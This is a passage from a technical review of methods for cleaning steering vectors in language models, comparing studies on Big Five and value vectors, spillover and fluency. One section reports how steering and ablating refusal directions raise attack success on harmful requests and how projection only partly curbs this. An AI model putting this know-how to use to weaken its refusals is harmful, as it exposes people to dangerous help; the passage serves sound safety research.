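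The sequential method might be expected to do better for some traits, because it removes all four of the other original directions from the last vector in the order, which joint orthonormalisation never does. The paper doesn't give the order, so readers can't check whether the traits that improved came late. If Neuroticism came last, as it does in the usual listing of the Big Five, removing all four directions did not help it at all.

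### How much of the difference is noise?

Each number in these tables is probably based on eight to ten answers steered up and as many steered down. As with Openness and Conscientiousness, the steps between scores for the other three targets match the number of questions for each trait in the 44-item inventory. The steps are usually ninths for Agreeableness, which has nine questions, and eighths for Extraversion and Neuroticism, which have eight each. A one-point change in the judge's rating of one answer moves the average by about 0.1.

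The shrunken-whitening and joint-orthonormalisation results probably come from the same vectors, so the differences between them give a rough idea of how much the scores vary between runs. Across the two models, half of the 50 scores in their tables match to two decimal places. The average difference is 0.09 points and the largest is 0.33.

This makes the overall drop in spillover look real, though small. The average largest spillover differs between these two versions by 0.05 points in Llama and 0.07 in Ministral. After joint orthonormalisation, it was lower than with the original vectors by 0.22 in Llama and 0.38 in Ministral. The comparison could understate the noise if both runs used the same random seed, because their answers would then be more alike than those of independent runs. Either way, a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 in a single cell is weak evidence of a real change.

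The 2025 study by Bhandari and colleagues measured target contrasts in the same two models as the follow-up, with nearly the same method. Its figures differ by an average of 0.45 points from the follow-up's figures for the original vectors, mostly because of Openness. This gap is larger than the average improvement from cleaning, though some of it may come from different steering strengths.

The score steps suggest that the judge rated all five traits on answers to the target trait's own questions. If so, more runs would not help. An answer about painting contains little evidence of Conscientiousness, so the judge may rate the answer's general tone instead. A cheerful, helpful answer could then score well on four traits. Asking all 44 questions with every vector and scoring each trait only on its own questions would show whether this happened.

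The choice of vectors and measurements seems to matter more than the cleaning method. For one pair of traits, *PERSONA* reports a large effect on the target and a negligible effect on the other trait without any cleaning. In the follow-up, average spillover in Llama was still about 69 per cent of the average target contrast after joint orthonormalisation.

### What the cleaned vectors still contain

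Joint orthonormalisation leaves part of the other traits' original directions in each vector, so some spillover should remain even if geometry alone determines how traits move, but less than was observed. On the published Big Five matrix, the method roughly halves the overlap between the Openness vector and the original Extraversion vector. If spillover were proportional to that overlap, it should roughly halve too. Steering Llama on Openness moved Extraversion by 2.9 points after partial removal and by 3.0 points after joint orthonormalisation. The matrix may not describe Llama's vectors exactly, but a moderate difference in the cosines would not explain the lack of improvement.

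The projection onto a few principal components may explain it. If the cleaned vectors went through that projection before steering, some overlap must have returned. According to the follow-up, the subspace stayed the same for all six versions.

The Big Five matrix can be used to estimate how much of the overlap removed by cleaning could return when the vectors are projected onto a subspace. Suppose the subspace is spanned by the first three principal components of the original vectors. Projecting the original Openness and Extraversion vectors onto it raises their cosine from 0.68 to 0.91, because the projection discards much of what distinguishes them. Projecting the jointly orthonormalised versions raises their cosine from 0 to about 0.85. In that case, the model received almost the same pair of directions before and after cleaning, and we would expect the Extraversion score to stay the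 same, as it did.

This is an inference from the description of the method, and the code may have worked differently. The researchers could check it by printing the cosines between the vectors they actually added to the activations. Until then, the study is weak evidence about how the model behaves when the vectors have no linear overlap.

Bhandari and colleagues also clean vectors averaged over many layers but add them at particular layers. If the direction for Extraversion changes from layer to layer, a vector orthogonal to the average direction can still overlap with the direction at the layer where it is added. Measuring the overlap separately at each steering layer would avoid this problem.

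### The workshop test

The NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reached a similar conclusion with sequential (Gram–Schmidt) orthogonalisation, which eliminated the overlap between the vectors but produced "negligible behavioral change".

This result is partly expected for the Big Five. Their vectors already had an effective rank close to the maximum, so most pairs probably had little overlap to remove. A vector that barely changes should produce behaviour that barely changes, however geometry and behaviour are related. The paper's ad hoc list of traits is a better test because its vectors overlapped more, so a null result there would be harder to dismiss.

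Even for the ad hoc list, averaging over all the traits would mix vectors from early in the order, which hardly change, with later ones that may lose a lot. Comparing the spillover from each trait with how much of its vector the method removed would be more informative.

*Persona Non Grata* (2026), which examines the safety of models given personas, reports an average cosine between trait vectors of about 0.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. These low averages may not mean that Big Five vectors need little cleaning, because positive and negative cosines can cancel out if they include both. The ten cosines in Bhandari and colleagues' matrix average 0.01, but their absolute values average 0.39 and reach 0.68. *Persona Non Grata* also found that the pattern of cosines was very similar in four models, with correlations of at least 0.898, which is closer agreement than noise around zero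 would produce.

### Removing every other direction

Pan and colleagues tested the correction that Bhandari and colleagues left out, but on values rather than personality. Their method multiplies the requested strengths by the inverse of the Gram matrix. When only one value is the target, the resulting vector is orthogonal to the original vectors for all the other values, and it points in the same direction as the vector left by projecting them all out at once.

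The experiment used 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the ethics of future generations. Each value's vector came from subtracting the model's activations under a neutral prompt from its activations when it played a persona with that value. The vectors overlapped heavily, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 for this and similar methods in Llama-3.1-8B, so there was more overlap to remove than in the Big Five matrix.

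In the main test, on 200 questions, DeepSeek-Chat compared each steered answer from Llama-3.2-3B with an unsteered one and decided which put more emphasis on a given value. A score of 50 per cent means that steering made no difference:

| Steering in Llama-3.2-3B | Target value | Other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| All other directions removed | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

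The correction more than doubled the gap between the target and the other values without weakening the effect on the target. Pan and colleagues found smaller gains in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap grew from 1.0 to 3.4 points on 100 questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B it grew by 4.7 points.

Before the correction, the other values averaged 49.4 per cent, which is almost no change. Afterwards, they averaged 42.9 per cent, so the steered answers tended to put less emphasis on them than unsteered answers did. Pan and colleagues count this as a success because they want the target to stand out from the rest, but the average got worse for someone who wants the untargeted traits to stay still. The averages may hide an improvement for particular pairs, since values that rose and values that fell could have cancelled out in the first average.

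The measurement method may contribute to this. An answer has limited space, and one that says more about social justice may say less about costs. A judge comparing two answers would then see the other values decline even if the vector had no direct effect on them. Personality traits don't compete for space in the same way, since an answer can be both more curious and more sociable. The same correction might therefore not push the other Big Five traits below their usual level.

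The judge's individual decisions were also fairly unreliable. Different judge models gave similar averages for each method but agreed only moderately on single comparisons, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The correction did not clearly beat prompting either. Telling the model to emphasise the target value produced a gap of 16.9 points on the same questions, which was not significantly different from the 14.0 points for corrected steering. Combining the two raised the gap to 27.7 points.

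## How much of the intended effect is lost?

Projecting other traits out of a steering vector removes part of what separated high-trait from low-trait text, so it could weaken the effect on the target trait. Reports on the Big Five conflict. In 2025, Bhandari and colleagues wrote that strict orthogonality made steering much weaker. In their 2026 follow-up, they found that the target traits moved about as much as before, but the answers became less fluent.

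### What the geometry predicts

A cleaned vector with retention r pushes activations r² times as far along the original direction as the original vector did, or r times as far after rescaling. With a retention of 0.8, the push falls to 64 per cent of its original size without rescaling and to 80 per cent with it.

These numbers would predict the loss of effect only if the trait grew in proportion to the push along the original vector. The part that projection removes may matter more or less than its length suggests. For example, removing the component that Openness shares with Extraversion would not reduce openness if that component only makes answers chattier, but it could reduce openness a lot if the component adds the enthusiasm that a judge interprets as curiosity.

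*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that cosine similarity can predict behaviour poorly. The experiment took steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in two models, and added to each a random vector of length one at right angles to it. If the steering vector also has length one, its cosine with the sum is 0.71. Yet behaviour differed on average by only 0.05 to 0.21 standard deviations. A random direction is more likely than a trait direction to have no effect, so this result doesn't show that projection is harmless.

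The value vectors that Pan and colleagues corrected are a closer test. Their published cosines for Llama-3.2-3B are enough to calculate each vector's retention after removing the other three. As before, a target effect of 50 per cent means that steering made no difference:

| Target value | Retention | Target effect, original vector | Target effect, corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 59.9% | 64.8% |
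| Technology and economics | 0.57 | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| Social justice | 0.46 | 52.7% | 59.4% |
| Ethics of future generations | 0.47 | 55.0% | 50.9% |

The last two vectors have almost the same retention, but one lost nearly all its effect while the other's effect grew stronger. They differed even though the correction also lengthens each vector until it pushes as far along its original direction as before, which makes the social justice vector about 2.2 times as long.

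The correction can remove more of the intended effect when someone wants two overlapping values. Pan and colleagues asked for equal emphasis on social justice and future generations, whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.87. On 50 questions, the requested values were 15.5 points ahead of the others with the original vectors and 3.5 points ahead with the corrected ones.

### Two reports on the Big Five

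In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Bhandari and colleagues say that making all five trait directions orthogonal led to a substantial drop in steering. They therefore removed only overlaps above 0.5. They also describe a significant drop after trying to separate just two traits, such as Agreeableness and Openness, but they give no figures for either drop.

The second claim is surprising, because Agreeableness and Openness have a cosine of only 0.373 in Bhandari and colleagues' matrix. Removing one from the other gives a retention of 0.93, so the predicted loss is 7 per cent with rescaling or 14 per cent without. They suggest, but don't test, that traits share components the model needs for coherent text, and that a vector without these components pushes activations outside their natural range.

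The 2026 study does give figures. These are the target contrasts Bhandari and colleagues report for the original vectors and after joint orthonormalisation:

| Target trait | Llama, original | Llama, cleaned | Ministral, original | Ministral, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
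| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 3.08 | 3.14 | 2.40 | 2.34 |

The small fall in Ministral comes entirely from Neuroticism, which the original vector also barely changed. The average for the other four traits rose slightly. The study's appendix gives the last Neuroticism figure as −0.13, which would lower the overall average to 2.29.

Joint orthonormalisation produces vectors of length one, so the fraction of the effect that remains should be r. The reported retention of 0.83 to 0.94 would put Llama's average contrast between 2.6 and 2.9, but it was 3.14. Noise probably doesn't explain the gap, because shrunken whitening, which seems to have used the same vectors, gave an average of 3.12.

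With selective removal, the lowest retention in Llama was 0.63, and Extraversion was the most affected trait, according to the study. If the 0.63 is for Extraversion, a proportional loss would have cut that trait's contrast from 3.0 to 1.9, but the measured contrast was 2.75.

### The cost in fluency

Bhandari and colleagues also had a judge rate fluency from 1 to 5. With orthogonal vectors, Llama's score for Extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. For Openness, it fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when steering up and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. They conclude that orthogonal vectors lack shared components needed for fluent writing.

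The comparison is weak because the higher scores come from the 2025 paper, not from the follow-up's original vectors. The 2025 vectors are not an uncleaned baseline, since overlaps above 0.5 had already been removed from them. They also steered Llama less strongly on Openness, with a contrast of 1.2 against 3.1 for the follow-up's original vector. That original vector moved the model much further from its usual behaviour before any cleaning, and stronger steering tends to make text less fluent.

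The amount of cleaning also made little difference. Openness scored about 4.4 and 2.8 after each of selective removal, partial removal and joint orthonormalisation, although these methods change the vectors by different amounts. Selective removal leaves at least one vector unchanged, and that vector may well be Openness, since its contrast was 3.1 both before and after. If so, cleaning cannot explain why fluency when steering Openness down was a point lower than in 2025.

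It is also unclear what the fluency score measures. Under the "fluency" prompt printed in the 2025 paper, the judge would rate how strongly an answer shows the trait. This is probably a copying error, because the trait and fluency scores differ widely. For example, Llama steered down on Neuroticism got 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency. But in both Llama and Ministral, fluency was lower at the less pleasant end of every trait, so the judge may have marked down sulky or anxious answers partly for their tone.

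In a single experiment on 50 questions, Pan and colleagues measured an average fluency of 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with the original value vectors and 4.00 with the corrected ones. Average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, was 2.27, 2.48 and 2.60 respectively. The correction therefore did little harm to writing quality, even though it lengthened the vectors.

Steering with cleaned vectors may also reduce a model's general ability. The 2025 study tested steered models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using vectors with only their overlaps above 0.5 removed. Llama's accuracy fell by at most 2.2 points on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and by at most 6 points on ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions. The follow-up reports no such tests, so the effect of stricter cleaning on general ability is unknown.

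### Can both reports be right?

The two studies may have used methods that remove different amounts of each trait vector. Bhandari and colleagues (2025) mention "poor per-trait retention", which doesn't sound like the result of joint orthonormalisation. On their matrix, joint orthonormalisation leaves Openness with a retention of 0.89, while removing all four other traits leaves 0.65. The loss would be far greater if they orthogonalised the vectors after projecting them onto three principal components, because a sequential method would then reduce the last two traits to almost nothing.

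In the follow-up, the same projection may have undone much of the cleaning, which would explain why neither the target contrast nor the spillover changed much.

A failure to rescale could also have weakened the steering in 2025. This is less likely, because the published procedure rescales every vector to length one after projecting it onto principal components. It would matter only if the researchers cleaned the vectors after that rescaling.

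The choice of α offers another explanation. The 2025 study used the largest α that kept average fluency at 3.5 or above, while the follow-up used the same α for all six of its versions. In the follow-up, steering down on Openness with cleaned vectors gave a fluency of about 2.8, which is below the 2025 minimum if that minimum applies to each trait. If the 2025 study lowered α until the text became fluent again, its steering would have been weaker. The same problem would then appear as a weaker effect in the 2025 study and as lower fluency in the follow-up. Neither paper reports whether this happened.

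The five-point scale could also hide a loss, because once a vector has pushed a score close to 1, a somewhat weaker vector can produce nearly the same score. In the 2025 results for Llama, Agreeableness scored 4.2 without steering, 4.5 steered up and 1.3 steered down, so 2.9 of the 3.2 points of contrast came from steering down. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* found the same imbalance for another set of personality measures. Some of its scores had a range of around 50 points, but none rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level. The follow-up reports only the difference between steering up and steering down, so readers can't tell how often scores came close to 1.

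The most plausible of these explanations seem to be that the 2025 method was harsher and that scores in the follow-up hit a ceiling. Repeating the test at half the strength and reporting the up and down scores separately would show whether there was a loss that the scale couldn't register.

### Comparing vectors at equal target effect

A fairer test of the original and cleaned vectors adjusts α until both move the target trait equally, then compares spillover, fluency and general ability. If both vectors use the same α and cleaning weakens the target effect, spillover will probably fall too, and lowering α for the original vector might have worked as well.

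These invented numbers show how much the choice can matter:

| Hypothetical vector | α | Target contrast | Average spillover | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Original | 6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Cleaned | 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Cleaned | 9 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

At α = 6, cleaning appears to cut spillover by 44 per cent, from 1.8 to 1.0, and slightly improve fluency, but the cleaned vector also moves the target less. At an equal contrast of 3.0, cleaning reduces spillover by only 17 per cent and lowers fluency by 0.6 points. At a contrast of 2.0, spillover also falls by 17 per cent, but fluency drops by only 0.2 points.

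The extra strength has side effects. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared vectors for 27 families of concepts in Gemma-2-2B and found a correlation of 0.96 between a vector's length and how much it disturbed the model's other predictions. Even when two vectors have the same average effect, their effects will differ on some prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the same vector steered some prompts strongly and others the wrong way, so both vectors need testing on the same questions.

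*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) accounts for unequal vector strength without tuning α. It builds vectors for two rival frameworks in the same way and measures how much more each vector raises its own framework's score than the rival vector does. A vector that is stronger overall has an advantage in one comparison and an equal disadvantage in the other, so averaging the two comparisons cancels most of the difference in strength. The test also limits how much coherence can fall and how much refusals can rise. A similar test could use the Openness and Extraversion vectors as a pair, before and after cleaning.

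A fuller approach is to plot side effects against target effect at many steering strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 methods on two Gemma models, though none of the methods projected untargeted trait directions out of a trait vector. Side effects generally rose with the target effect. No activation steering method beat a written prompt on target effect without causing more side effects overall.

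The nearest thing to this test for cleaned vectors is a small experiment by Pan and colleagues, who tried five strengths of the original and corrected value vectors in Llama-3.2-3B:

| Vector | α | Target value | Other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% |
| Corrected | 15 | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Original | 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% |
| Corrected | 20 | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| Corrected | 26 | 73.8% | 63.3% |
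| Corrected | 35 | 80.0% | 55.2% |
| Corrected | 45 | 80.0% | 47.3% |

At every α that Pan and colleagues tested, the corrected vectors separated the target from the other values better than the original vectors did, by 6 to 21 points. That advantage almost disappears when the vectors are compared at equal effect on the target. However, the corrected vectors reached 80 per cent on the target with much less effect on the other values, while the original vectors did not reach 80 per cent at any strength tested. Each row of results uses only 20 questions, and Pan and colleagues warn that a swing of 10 points is within the noise.

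In their main experiment, however, which used 200 questions, the target effects of the original and corrected vectors were already within two points of each other. The score for the other values was 6.5 points lower with the corrected vectors. But the target effects matched less closely when people compared a sample of the same answers. They chose the steered answer as putting more emphasis on the target value 33 per cent of the time for the corrected vectors and 15 per cent for the originals. By that measure, the corrected vectors were considerably stronger, and a fair comparison would have to reduce their strength.

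## Does projection work better when the untargeted behaviour is refusal?

Steering a chat model towards a trait unrelated to refusal can make it refuse harmful requests less often. Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector has consistently reduced this side effect, but not by much. In the largest test, at least three quarters of the side effect remained in every model.

### Why refusal is a useful test

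Researchers have studied the refusal direction more closely than any personality direction. They usually find it by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it makes the model answer harmful ones. Wang, Miehling and colleagues explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) that adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Adding the Big Five directions can produce the matching behaviour, but ablating them in small Llama models had no reliable effect.

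Refusals are also easier to score than personality. A judge only has to decide whether an answer gives harmful help, and the harmful requests are separate from any questions about the target trait. In *Persona Non Grata*, pairs of automated judges agreed with a kappa of 0.61 to 0.72 on which answers were safe, compared with 0.39 for the judges in Pan and colleagues' value experiment. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it turns down.

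### How well overlap predicts the side effect

In March 2026, Li and colleagues published tests of six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They built vectors for nine behaviours, including Openness, sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct, by contrasting the two possible answers to multiple-choice questions. They then steered each model and gave it 100 harmful requests, both as written and in two kinds of adversarial prompt, called A and B here.

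Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50. The openness and sycophancy vectors generally made the models answer harmful requests more often. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them answer such requests less often, which is unexpected given its meaning.

The vectors' overlap with refusal predicted these effects much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how fast attack success rose with steering strength, then fitted a line relating that rate to the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. With type A prompts, the cosine explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variance in five models, but only 2 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B. It explained 61 to 92 per cent with plain requests and 64 to 98 per cent with type B prompts. By comparison, Ong and colleagues found that cosine-type measures explained at most 23 per cent of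 the variance in side effects across many behaviours.

Each line is based on only nine vectors, so these percentages are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a value of 87 per cent is roughly 50 to 97 per cent. However, the same pattern appeared with harmless requests. A "self-awareness" vector that pointed away from refusal lowered the false refusal rate in the Qwen models, and a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which pointed towards refusal, raised it sharply.

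### Removing the refusal component

Li and colleagues then used plain projection to remove the refusal direction from every steering vector. The table shows the average size of the change in attack success, in percentage points, before and after this correction. The averages cover all nine behaviours and all steering strengths:

| Model | Plain requests | Type A prompts | Type B prompts | Average reduction |
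|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.7 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.5 → 1.2 | 2.8 → 2.1 | 4.9 → 3.7 | 25% |
| Gemma-7B | 4.2 → 3.5 | 5.6 → 4.7 | 4.3 → 3.8 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 → 2.4 | 13.5 → 11.2 | 8.2 → 6.2 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.3 → 2.5 | 20.6 → 17.4 | 15.6 → 12.6 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2 → 1.8 | 12.7 → 10.2 | 17.9 → 14.5 | 19% |

The side effect shrank in all 18 combinations of model and prompt, so the reduction is probably not due to chance. But between 75 and 89 per cent of the side effect remained, and some of the reductions were smaller than one answer in a hundred.

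The experiment did not measure whether the target behaviours survived the correction. Retention was probably high, at least in the two largest models. The fitted lines for these models are very steep, and attack success can change by at most 100 points between the strongest negative and the strongest positive steering, which implies that no vector's cosine with refusal was much above 0.4 in absolute value. Retention would then be at least about 0.92, so weaker steering can explain only a small part of the improvement. The intended effect probably survived too, although retention has predicted behaviour poorly in other experiments.

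The improvement is much smaller than the fitted lines suggest. If the push along the refusal direction caused the side effect, removing it should leave only the part that the line doesn't explain. For Qwen2.5-14B with type A prompts, the line explains 91 per cent of the variance, so the typical effect should fall by about 70 per cent, to √0.09, or 0.3, of its original size. The measured fall was 16 per cent. This calculation assumes that a vector orthogonal to refusal has no effect on average, and it compares slopes with average changes, but the gap seems too large for those simplifications to explain.

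A large cosine with refusal is therefore a good warning sign, but projecting out the refusal component leaves most of the danger. Li and colleagues suggest that either refusal occupies several dimensions and they removed only one, or later layers rebuild the missing component.

Another approach optimises for refusal behaviour directly instead of relying on one fixed direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) searches for a modified steering vector, penalising any drop in the probability of words that signal a refusal, compared with the unsteered model. The search also penalises false refusals and changes to the steered model's answers on prompts that bring out the target behaviour. Within those limits, the modified vector can make refusal stronger than it was without steering.

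Projection is also a step in building other safety vectors. *ALTSTEER* (2026) contrasts refusals that include an explanation with bare refusals to find a direction for constructive answers. It then projects out the refusal direction at each layer, in case the contrast has not cancelled it completely.

### How Big Five vectors overlap with refusal

*Persona Non Grata* measured the overlap between refusal and all five personality traits in Llama-3.1-8B, and steered the model up and down on each. It did not test projection. The cosines below are averages over the eight layers where the experiment added the vectors:

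| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Attack success, steered up | Attack success, steered down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

Conscientiousness points furthest from refusal, and Neuroticism is the only trait that points towards it. For every trait except Extraversion, whose cosine with refusal is closest to zero, steering is more dangerous in the direction that leads away from refusal. The overlaps are small, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports similar ones for another persona vector, with cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. Removing refusal from the Conscientiousness vector would leave a retention of 0.99, a far smaller change than removing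 Extraversion from the Openness vector.

But overlap with the refusal direction cannot explain why all ten ways of steering made the model less safe. With a neutral persona, Llama answered only 3 to 4 per cent of the harmful requests. Steering down on Conscientiousness pushes activations towards refusal, yet it raised attack success to 29.5 per cent. Projection would remove that protective push, so it might make this vector more dangerous. Someone who cares only about safety could remove the refusal component only when it points away from refusal, though the model might then refuse more harmless requests.

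In the main experiment, average attack success under steering was far higher in Llama-3.1-8B (62 per cent) than in Gemma-3-27B (11 per cent), Qwen3.5-9B (9 per cent) or Qwen3.5-27B (4 per cent). Some of this difference may come from the steering strength, because the researchers used vectors of length one and an α of 1 in every model. They raised α to 4 for two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models to make the effects measurable. At that strength, steering towards higher Conscientiousness and Agreeableness together made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer 60 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 29 per cent for the neutral persona. QwQ-32B averaged only 9 per cent.

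### More than one refusal direction

Models refuse for many reasons, and different kinds of refusal have different directions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues extracted eleven such directions for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026). Some came from requests involving crime or hate speech, and others from requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly orthogonal.

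Suppose a steering vector has a dot product of −0.2 with each of two refusal directions, and the cosine between those directions is 0.5. Projecting out the first direction changes the dot product with the second to −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1, so half of the push against the second kind of refusal remains.

Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model mentioned the law or said it had no body. Their effects differed more clearly when they were ablated. After Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction, the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

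They also built one direction from a mixture of all eleven kinds of request. Depending on the model, ablating it stopped 70 to 87 per cent of the refusals in a combined test, while ablating the main safety direction stopped only 2 to 14 per cent. The lower figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, unless most of the test prompts were other kinds of request. The mixed direction still looks like a better candidate for projection, because it covers more of what the different kinds of refusal share.

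Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that one direction was enough to switch safety refusals on or off in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and that using two, three or five dimensions added little. Refusals that came from an instruction to decline every request were harder to control, and even removing five dimensions did not suppress them reliably without damaging the text.

A single direction can be enough to switch refusal off, but a steering vector may also weaken refusal through other directions. Wang and colleagues found that different extraction methods gave distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well. A steering vector made orthogonal to one of these could still push against another.

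### Why the result is better than for the Big Five

The average reduction of 11 to 25 per cent is slightly larger than the 7 and 15 per cent in Bhandari and colleagues' results for the Big Five. The two sets of figures measure different things, so the size of the difference means little, but there are several reasons to expect projection to work better when the untargeted behaviour is refusal.

The most obvious reason is that Li and colleagues removed the whole component along their refusal direction, while each cleaned Big Five vector kept part of the other traits' original directions. Li and colleagues also scored refusal on separate requests, while the Big Five judge probably rated every trait on the same answers.

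The refusal and Big Five directions were also chosen by different standards. Li and colleagues compared candidate refusal directions from many layers and chose the one whose ablation best suppressed refusal, excluding those that changed answers to harmless requests too much. The Big Five directions only had to separate high-trait from low-trait text, which doesn't show that the model uses them to express the traits.

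Refusal may also be a simpler target because developers train it deliberately, while a model can show Extraversion through its choice of topics, enthusiasm or the number of questions it asks. If that is the main reason projection works better for refusal, improving the projection will help less with personality. One test would be to select the Extraversion direction as carefully as the refusal direction, remove all of it from the Openness vector, and score Extraversion on its own questions.

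## Why do other traits still move once the overlap is removed?

Removing the overlap between two trait vectors sets one dot product to zero at one layer. The untargeted trait can still move if the removal missed part of its direction, or if later layers convert the cleaned vector into a change in that trait. It can also move because the model conditions on the steered text it has already generated, or appear to move because a judge counts one behaviour under two traits. Most of these explanations don't require traits to interact in complicated ways. The evidence so far is consistent with incomplete removal and ordinary linear processing in later layers, and double counting by the judge probably contributes in the Big Five experiments.

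Bhandari and colleagues interpret the coupling that remained after their cleaning as movement along "a broader social axis", and their scores for Llama are consistent with this. After joint orthonormalisation, a single pattern of changes, in which Neuroticism falls and the other four traits rise, accounts for 88 per cent of the sum of the squared scores when scaled up or down for each vector. The figure would be about 52 per cent if the cleaned vectors acted on the traits exactly as the published Big Five matrix predicts. Something after the orthonormalisation makes the five vectors act more alike than expected from their geometry.

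### Incomplete removal

Projection removes an estimate of the untargeted direction, and the estimate may be off. Let ρ be the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one, and let c be the steering vector's dot product with the true direction. Projection subtracts cρ times the estimated direction, which itself has a component of ρ along the true one. If the error in the estimate is random, and so nearly orthogonal to the steering vector, the dot product that remains is

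c − cρ² = c(1 − ρ²)

Projecting out an estimated trait direction leaves 10 per cent of the original dot product if the estimate has a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction, 19 per cent if the cosine is 0.9, and 51 per cent if it is 0.7.

Noise of this kind can't explain the refusal results. It would leave 75 to 89 per cent of the side effect only if Li and colleagues' refusal direction had a cosine of 0.33 to 0.5 with the true one, which is implausibly low for a direction they selected because ablating it suppressed refusal. The Big Five vectors come from thousands of examples per trait, so random error should be small there too. Building the untargeted direction twice, from two halves of the data, would be a simple check. If the errors are independent, the cosine between the two versions is about ρ², where ρ is the cosine between a direction built from half the examples and the true one.

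A precise estimate can still be incomplete if the trait occupies several dimensions. Sociability at a party and assertiveness in a meeting both count as Extraversion, but the model may represent them along different directions. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied simpler concepts, such as tense and sentiment, using sparse autoencoders. These break activations into many features, with only a few active at once. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy for a concept levelled off, so removing a single feature could easily leave the concept in place. The concept doesn't necessarily have ten dimensions, though, because an autoencoder can split one direction into several features.

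The steering vector may also overlap with untargeted directions that nobody removed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, which can't all be orthogonal, so changing one must affect another. Five traits can easily be orthogonal in several thousand dimensions, but a model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. An Openness vector that is orthogonal to the other four traits could still overlap with cheerfulness or talkativeness, which would make the answers sound more extraverted.

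In the Big Five experiments, removal was incomplete for more ordinary reasons. Joint orthonormalisation leaves part of each original direction in place, and a later projection may have restored much of the overlap. The vectors were also averaged over many layers but added at particular ones. If the averaged Extraversion direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction at the steering layer, the formula above suggests that about 36 per cent of the overlap would remain even after a full projection, although differences between layers are not random noise.

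To test incomplete removal separately from other explanations, one could estimate the untargeted trait at the steering layer from several unrelated sets of text, then remove one dimension, two, four and so on. If incomplete removal is the cause, spillover should keep falling as more dimensions are removed, and it should fall more than when the same number of random dimensions is removed. The target contrast needs to stay equal throughout.

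### What later layers do to a cleaned vector

A judge sees the model's words, which depend on what all the later layers do with the added vector. Let h be the activation at the steering layer and w the readout direction for an untargeted trait at a later layer. If v' is the cleaned vector, the change in the readout is

change = α w·Jv' + ½α² v'ᵀHv' + smaller terms

J is the Jacobian of the layers in between, a matrix of how fast each coordinate of the later activation changes with each coordinate of the earlier one. H contains the second derivatives of the readout, which describe how its first derivatives change.

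Projection makes v' orthogonal to some direction u at the steering layer. But the first term equals α(Jᵀw)·v', which is zero only if v' is orthogonal to Jᵀw. Jᵀw is the later readout direction w mapped back to the steering layer, and it may differ from u.

Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, J equals the identity matrix plus the effect of all the updates:

w·Jv' = w·v' + w·(J − I)v'

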